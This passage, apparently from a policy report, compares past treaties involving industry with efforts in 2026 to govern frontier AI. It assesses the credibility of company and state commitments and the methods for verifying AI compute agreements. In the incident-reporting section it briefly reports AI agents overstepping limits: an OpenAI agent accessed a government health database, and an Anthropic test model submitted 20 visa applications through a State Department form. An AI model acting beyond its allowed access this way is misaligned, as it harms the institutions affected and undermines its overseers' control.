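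Senators also attached conditions to their approval of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists 28. One barred inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the United States, which Krepon thought would encourage countries such as China and Iran to do the same. The Senate thus weakened inspections that companies had spent years making acceptable to themselves.

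The comparison with AI fails mainly because the chemical industry no longer made what the treaty banned. Congress had also voted in 1985 to start destroying America's chemical weapons. AI developers, by contrast, would have to accept limits on their main product, and the Pentagon wants more of it.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but contains no way to check compliance. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added one (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Inspectors would have visited American drug companies, among other sites. Gillian Woollett's 1998 essay, *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, discusses the concerns of PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association.

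PhRMA accepted annual declarations of certain facilities and investigations of suspected violations, but it opposed routine visits to plants under no suspicion. It thought the risk to trade secrets outweighed the value of such visits, while many arms control experts considered them essential. Its opposition stemmed partly from an incident in 1994, when the State Department mishandled a foreign inspection visit to a Pfizer facility and left the industry warier.

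On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, saying it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The United States was the only country to reject it, according to *The Power of Prevention* (2001). Because the talks worked by consensus, a single country's refusal was enough to block the protocol.

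Drug companies got what they wanted on routine visits, but it is less clear that they caused the decision. *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty*, a November 2001 article in the trade publication BioCentury, reported that the companies' fear of industrial espionage had prompted President George W. Bush to withdraw. On the day of the rejection, Mahley had denied that lobbying was the reason. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a government review that found 37 serious problems with the draft. Officials concluded that the draft would endanger trade secrets and legitimate research on defences against germ weapons, and would still fail to catch cheats.

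Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Even if they were right about the merits, the government had its own reasons for rejecting the protocol. Industry probably mattered most earlier, when its demands for control over what inspectors could see helped weaken the draft. American officials then complained that it was too weak to work.

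The same could happen with AI. A government that disliked inspections could later cite the 2026 Paris Call's loose wording on outside evaluation as proof that inspections achieve nothing.

Biology was also harder to inspect than chemistry. Chemical inspectors can often look for tonnes of a listed substance, but a few living cells can grow into a large quantity, and a plant that makes vaccine can switch to making weapons agents. According to Dando and Whitby, Mahley said in 2010 that one American concern had been that many people saw the chemical treaty as a model for the biological one. After the talks had collapsed, CSIS brought together more than a dozen industry experts to look for methods that would suit their plants and to plan trial inspections, citing the chemical industry's example.

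AI is easier to inspect than biology in that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But stolen AI secrets are easier to use. A thief with a copy of a model's parameters could run the model on rented computers, while an inspector who memorised a drug company's process would still need a factory to use it. The companies' attitudes also differ, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let in outside evaluators, though on their own terms.

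### Climate and "We Are Still In"

On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gases. Within days, American states, cities and companies published a statement, "We Are Still In". Inside Climate News' *Over 1,400 U.S. Cities, States and Businesses* reported that the signatories had committed to meeting the Paris targets and had called Trump's decision "a grave mistake". RMI, an American clean energy institute, counted more than 900 companies among the signatories at the start, and later 1,641 businesses and investors.

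American AI developers were in a similar position in 2026, when companies wanted an international commitment and the president did not. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the coalition addressed foreign governments directly. At the UN climate conference in Bonn that November, it presented a report on climate action by American states, cities and businesses. *By the Numbers*, published by WRI, an environmental research institute that worked on the report, noted that the Paris Agreement's American supporters would together be the world's third-largest economy. The United States had promised in Paris to report its progress, as Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York and one of the coalition's leaders, pointed out in remarks quoted by PBS, and the coalition was taking over some of that reporting.

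The pledges delivered less than the size of the coalition suggests. In 2018 its own researchers estimated that existing policies and market trends would cut American emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level by 2025, short of the country's Paris target of 26 to 28%. A good deal of that cut would have happened without any pledge, as when power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas, so the coalition's own contribution was smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

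Many companies also signed without setting a target that outsiders could check. WRI's *As Trump Steps Away from Paris Climate Agreement* counted 107 American companies that had set, or promised to set, science-based targets since June 2017. Some signatories already had targets before then, but 107 is still small beside the 1,641 signatories. WRI also warned that federal deregulation threatened to hold the country back. Two organisations that had worked on the coalition's research wrote in Common Dreams (2020) that its members' policies could form a "secure foundation" for a new American contribution, but that the federal government should still rejoin the agreement.

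The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, after Joe Biden became president. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and America Is All In (2025), the coalition's successor, promised to carry on. Companies kept supporting the agreement through both withdrawals but did not prevent either one. No other country followed the United States out during the first withdrawal. The American companies' support may have helped, but other governments had plenty of other reasons to stay, and it is hard to say whether the companies made any difference.

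AI differs from climate in how much partial participation achieves. Every tonne of carbon a company avoids emitting helps a little, whatever its competitors do, but holding back a dangerous AI model achieves much less if a competitor releases one. The climate coalition also included states such as California, which can pass emissions laws, whereas no American state or federal government has signed the 2026 Paris Call.

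### The first Paris Call

American companies had signed one of Macron's initiatives without their government once before the 2026 text on AI. In November 2018 he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which set out nine principles, including protecting elections and the basic infrastructure of the internet from attack, and stopping companies from hacking back at their attackers. About 50 governments supported it at the launch, along with hundreds of companies and other organisations. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and IBM signed, but the United States, China and Russia did not.

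Microsoft had campaigned for a stronger agreement than the Paris Call. In 2017 its president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would commit governments to sparing civilians from cyberattacks in peacetime. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this, because it spends heavily on defending its customers from government hackers. The Paris Call was what Microsoft could get, and it was voluntary, with no inspectors or penalties.

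Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support for the Paris Call in November 2021, three years after the companies had signed. The companies may have helped by making the text more familiar and harder to dismiss as a French project, but the change of president is a simpler explanation, especially as Harris was in Paris to repair relations with France after a quarrel over submarines. American support did not lead to the kind of treaty Smith had wanted.

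A call can do little about those who ignore it, as Russia showed in 2020 when its hackers broke into American government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. Microsoft was among the victims.

A future American president could sign the 2026 Paris Call in the same way, since it also relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. But the cyberspace text dealt largely with attacks by others and required little change in what the companies sold. A text that limited how fast Anthropic and OpenAI could improve their models would be harder for them to sign and for a president to support.

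### What went with success

The table compares the conditions that people most often credit for the ozone and chemical weapons treaties.

| Case | Did industry have a substitute? | Could industry accept the checks? | Was Washington willing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Promising chemicals, unfinished | Yes: countries report production and trade | Yes, by 1987 | Binding cuts, tightened in 1990 |
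| Chemical weapons | Not needed: it no longer made the weapons | Yes, after field tests | Not the Senate in 1996; yes in 1997 | Ratified with 28 conditions |
| Biological weapons | None | Not routine visits | No | No protocol |
| Climate | Partly: cheaper, cleaner power | Voluntary reporting only | No in 2017, yes in 2021, no in 2025 | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Cyberspace | None | No checks proposed | No in 2018, yes in 2021 | The United States joined a voluntary text |

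The US government became willing to join these agreements for different reasons. For climate and cyberspace, the main reason was an election. For chemical weapons, it was partly a Senate deadline, because missing it would have hurt American exports. The ozone treaty also threatened the trade of countries that stayed out, so both binding treaties gave companies a reason to fear being left out.

That pressure would be weaker in AI because American companies make many of the best models, and a group of countries that excluded the United States would lose access to them. A threat to the developers' sales in a large market such as Europe would be closer to what the chemical companies feared in 1997.

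Acceptable inspection rules also seem important, but the biological weapons talks don't prove it. Drug companies opposed routine visits and the Bush administration disliked the whole protocol, so nobody can tell whether better inspection rules would have saved it. There is even less evidence that substitute products matter, because the ozone case is the only one where a new product clearly changed a major company's interests.

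Five hand-picked cases could not establish a rule even if they all supported the same conclusion. Scholars often study the ozone and chemical weapons treaties partly because they succeeded, and other cases would suggest a different conclusion. Tobacco companies could not replace tobacco with a more profitable product, and they fought the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control. Most governments joined it anyway. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but has never ratified it.

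## Whose commitments should a negotiating partner rely on?

When the United States joined the chemical weapons treaty, its government had promised to obey the ban, its companies had accepted inspections, and the inspectors knew roughly what to look for. A foreign government negotiating over AI in late 2026 can rarely count on all three. A developer may have made a promise that its home government won't support, or a government may have made one that nobody can check.

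### Three possible answers

The first argument for relying only on states is that a state can bind every developer in its territory, including those that refuse to promise anything and those that don't exist yet. If five American companies promised not to release models that could help with biological weapons and a sixth refused, a terrorist could use the sixth company's model, whereas a law could bind all six companies.

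States often use only part of this power. In August 2026 the Trump administration was finishing a security review process for new models, but it would cover only "closed" models, which developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that companies could choose whether to take part and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. A foreign government would therefore not know what a model's review had covered, or perhaps whether anyone had reviewed the model. Elections can also reverse a state's position, as they repeatedly did with American climate policy.

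Developers control their models, usually learn of dangers first, and can act within days, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in August. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home state. A government that listened only to Washington might therefore miss an offer a company was willing to make. But a company can promise only its own conduct, and competitors or its home government may stop it from keeping that promise.

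The third answer is to rely on neither without verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. Verification lets rivals make a deal without trusting each other. But requiring it for every commitment would rule out some useful agreements. The incident hotline between Washington and Beijing requires so little of each side that it is worth having even if the other side sometimes fails to call. Verification matters much more when a government would act on the promise, for example by delaying its own most advanced model.

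### Costly signals

A government or company that intends to break a promise has good reason to sound sincere. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people can't credibly reveal what only they know if others can see that they have a reason to misrepresent it.

According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to show that states can make their commitments more credible by limiting their own options. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can't easily retreat, and its enemy knows this.

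*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they make backing down harmful to themselves, for instance by making a promise in public so that voters will be angry if they break it. They sink costs when they commit resources in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. Sinking costs shows that a leader cares about the issue, but it gives the leader no further reason to keep the promise afterwards. A negotiating partner worried about whether a promise will still hold next year should therefore usually prefer one that would hurt the leader to break.

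CSET applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. The table gives its definitions with examples from 2026.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public promise | Amodei's public promise to admit outside evaluators |
| Sunk costs | At the start | OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | The computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring needs |
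| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender may recover some of the cost | Research on making models easier to interpret, which may also improve the product |

An expensive act doesn't prove that whoever takes it is sincere. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) analyses a model in which mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war. Leaders in the model sometimes bluff, which they would not do if mobilisation had only one of these effects. An expensive testing laboratory gives an AI company a more reliable product and a better reputation, so a company might similarly build one even if it did not intend to delay a release after a bad test result.

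CSET also found that commitments can become more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. Amodei and Kratsios gave conflicting messages at the Security Council, so a foreign government that heard both had good reason to doubt that Anthropic could deliver the common standards it was asking for.

### Five tests for a promise

A negotiating partner can put five questions to any promise, whether a company or a state makes it.

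- **Authority:** Can the speaker make this promise for everyone whose conduct matters?
- **Control:** Can the speaker bring about the promised conduct, or does someone else decide?
- **Durability:** Would the promise survive a new leader, a stronger competitor or a fall in revenue?
- **Visibility:** Would others find out about a breach, and would they find out soon enough to respond?
- **Cost:** What would the speaker lose by breaking the promise?

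Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because one failure can make the other answers irrelevant. For example, even a huge penalty won't deter a breach that is impossible to detect.

| Test | Company slows its releases | Company reports incidents | Company refuses military use | State promises to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Its own models only | Its own incidents only | Its own products only | Every developer in its territory |
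| Control | Strong | Strong, once it notices the incident | Weak after delivery | Depends on the legislature |
| Durability | Weak if rivals catch up | Fairly good, since reporting is cheap | Mixed: Anthropic held firm and Google did not | Weak until a law passes |
| Visibility | Good for releases, poor for internal work | Poor, unless a victim notices | Poor for classified use | Good |
| Cost of breaking it | Mostly reputation | Low unless a law requires reports | Mostly reputation | Low before a law passes |

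A pledge to slow releases may miss the main danger, because a company could keep improving its models internally and using them to build better ones. In November, Amodei addressed this by pledging to delay training and internal research use. Outsiders would find such delays harder to check than public releases, so a foreign government would depend on METR's staff inside Anthropic to notice a breach.

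Reporting an incident takes little effort, but the company usually decides whether to disclose it. The Center on International Cooperation describes an exception in which Australia's prime minister disclosed, on the day of the September Security Council meeting, that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A government can report break-ins that it detects in its own systems, but not a model's misbehavior inside a company's laboratory.

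According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the White House tried on 9 October to make reporting compulsory, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. A model that Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic told the department in October. None of the applications was processed.

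Trump's new AI task force called incident reporting a national security obligation and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. The mandate makes the American side of the hotline with China somewhat more dependable because officials can now demand the information they would need to pass on, though it doesn't entitle any other country to that information.

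A company that refuses military work controls what it sells but not what the customer does with it, as Anthropic's Pentagon contract showed. Keeping such a promise can also harm the company more than breaking it, though the harm may not last. Two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

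A state clearly has the authority to promise regulation, but the main weakness of such a promise is that it may not last, as Britain's unkept manifesto promise shows. In the United States, the White House was considering whether to turn its voluntary September accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A foreign government should not rely on either prospect as much as it would on a law. To undo a law, a later government must usually persuade the legislature to repeal it, and other countries can see this happening.

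### Five pledges or one state rule

An invented example shows why a less reliable promise can sometimes be worth more. Suppose a country has five frontier developers, and each pledges not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each keeps its pledge with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A terrorist needs only one such model, so all five companies must keep their pledges to prevent access. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which leaves about a two-thirds chance that at least one company releases a dangerous model.

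Now suppose the state promises to forbid such releases. Its rule holds with probability 0.6, and when it holds, all five developers comply. The state is less reliable than any one company, but the chance of no breach is 0.6, nearly twice as high as with the companies' pledges. With only two developers, the pledges would do slightly better, at 0.64. With five, each company would have to be about 90% reliable for the pledges to match the state's rule.

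The companies' decisions may not be independent. They face many of the same competitors, so one powerful foreign model could give all five a reason to break their pledges at once. If they always act alike, the chance that all five keep their pledges is 0.8, which makes the pledges more reliable than the state's rule. Suppose instead that the companies all act alike with probability *c* and otherwise decide independently. The chance of no breach is then 0.8*c* + 0.33(1 − *c*), which is higher than the state's 0.6 once *c* exceeds about 0.58.

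Clauses like OpenAI's, which tie a company's safeguards to what its rivals do, make breaches more correlated. But they may also lower each company's reliability below 0.8, so they don't necessarily make the pledges safer.

The comparison also changes if every breach adds to the harm, as when each failure to report an incident deprives other developers of a warning. Five companies that each break their pledge with probability 0.2 commit one breach on average. If the state's promise fails with probability 0.4, and all five companies break the rule whenever it does, the average is 0.4 × 5, or two breaches, so the companies' pledges are better. Their advantage grows if several breaches together do disproportionate harm, for example because emergency services can cope with one cyberattack but not with five. The last column of the table represents this by squaring the number of breaches, so that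 two breaches do four times as much harm as one.

| Arrangement | Chance of no breach | Average number of breaches | Average harm, if harm is the number of breaches squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent pledges | 0.33 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Five pledges, with companies always acting alike | 0.80 | 1 | 5 |
| State rule alone, with five breaches if it fails | 0.60 | 2 | 10 |
| State rule backed by five independent pledges | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

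In the last row, the companies fall back on their own pledges if the state's rule fails. Adding the rule improves on the independent pledges in every column. It would also raise the chance of no breach from 0.80 to 0.92 for companies that always act alike. A negotiating partner that can get both kinds of promise should therefore take both, unless companies would treat the end of the state's rule as permission to drop their own pledges.

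The example has one country, but a country's rule doesn't bind foreign developers. If a dangerous model could come from either of two countries, and each country's rule held independently with probability 0.6, the chance that both held would be 0.36. Adding countries lowers the chance that every promise holds, just as adding companies does.

### What inspectors can and cannot confirm

These probabilities depend partly on verification, because a company or state is more likely to keep a promise if others would detect a breach. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm both that known data centres are being used as their owners declare and that nobody is using chips the inspectors don't know about.

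The verification methods available now for known data centres rely mainly on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't yet exist. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews also need little preparation, but a small or loyal group might keep a secret.

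Technical methods could eventually produce more exact evidence. Chips could record their own activity for inspectors to analyse, or devices attached to the chips could intercept the data passing between them and measure their power use. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined violator could get around such methods until engineers had made substantial progress. Neither side wants to trust a device the other built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Analysts would still have to work out from the recording whether the owner had followed the rules.

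Hidden chips are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch AI knew which buildings housed the chips for only 15% of the total, though it had searched only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

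Satellites can reliably find a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because it needs distinctive cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. If developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, inspectors will have to search for ever smaller facilities among many more ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail before efforts to monitor known facilities or track new chips. New chips are easier to track because a few companies dominate the supply chain.

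Inspectors can sometimes check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server, although a slow one could have an innocent cause. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that governments could try out such methods on export controls before relying on them for an AI agreement. It also notes that the methods are meant to detect violations and can't enforce compliance on their own.

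A limit on research would be harder to check than a limit on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a violator might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster, then use the results in a large training run on chips that inspectors monitor. The inspectors could still look for suspicious new methods during that run, but they would have to recognise them.

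Of the four promises tested above, these methods would help most with a slowdown, if it covered training as well as releases. Inspectors could probably confirm that a company had stopped a large training run at a known data centre, but not that it had stopped everywhere. Counting chips would reveal little about unreported incidents, so whistleblowers and embedded evaluators would matter more. Checking a promise about military use would require access to classified systems, which no major power is likely to grant to a rival. Even perfect verification can't show that a rule is the right one, since an inspector might confirm that a model had passed the agreed biological weapons test when the test was too easy.

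### Combined arrangements

Governments could sign an agreement that sets out the companies' duties in an annex. Each government would promise the others that its developers would follow the annex, and would pass a law requiring them to. The annex could set deadlines for incident reports and define what evaluators may see. Companies would help write rules that work in practice, as the chemical industry did. The annex should identify developers by something measurable, such as the computing power they use for training, because a list of names would leave out new companies. It should also be easier to amend than the agreement, since tests will improve. The main obstacle in late 2026 is that the US government doesn't want such an agreement.

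Developers can also make agreements directly with foreign testing institutes, as several have with Britain's AI Security Institute. These agreements are quick to make and produce useful information, but companies give the institute access voluntarily. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

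In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost some of its access without a formal order. The day after Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted an American official who explained the request by saying "because they're American companies". Seventeen days later the administration reversed itself. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work.

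The reversal is good news for Britain, but seventeen days is a long time when a company can release a model two days after rating it Critical. These agreements provide good visibility but poor control, because a third party can suspend them with a request. Britain could ask Washington to sign as well, and to promise notice and a time limit if it wanted to test a model first. American officials could still test first, which seems to be what they mainly wanted, but an indefinite delay would be harder to justify.

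A cheaper safeguard is to share the tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other national institutes, including the American one, already use the British institute's free evaluation software. If Britain lost access to a model again, American testers could run a British test and send back the result. Britain would be trusting the American government's report, but that is better than having no result.

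Rules can also be written to take effect only once rivals commit to them too. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, could not enter into force until countries representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals it restricted had joined. An AI agreement could similarly require companies to wait 60 days before using new models for AI research. The requirement would start only once both the United States and China had passed the necessary laws, so neither country would have to restrict its companies before the other did.

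A conditional rule imposes a duty when rivals behave well, whereas OpenAI's clause loosens one when a rival behaves badly. But the rule would probably need a similar exit, because neither government would keep waiting if the other had stopped waiting. If one side then wrongly accused the other, the exit could end the whole agreement. To reduce that risk, negotiators could require an inspection before either side suspends a duty, and let a state suspend only the duty its rival had broken. Inspectors could probably settle a dispute about a large, known data centre, but they have no dependable way to settle one about a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips.
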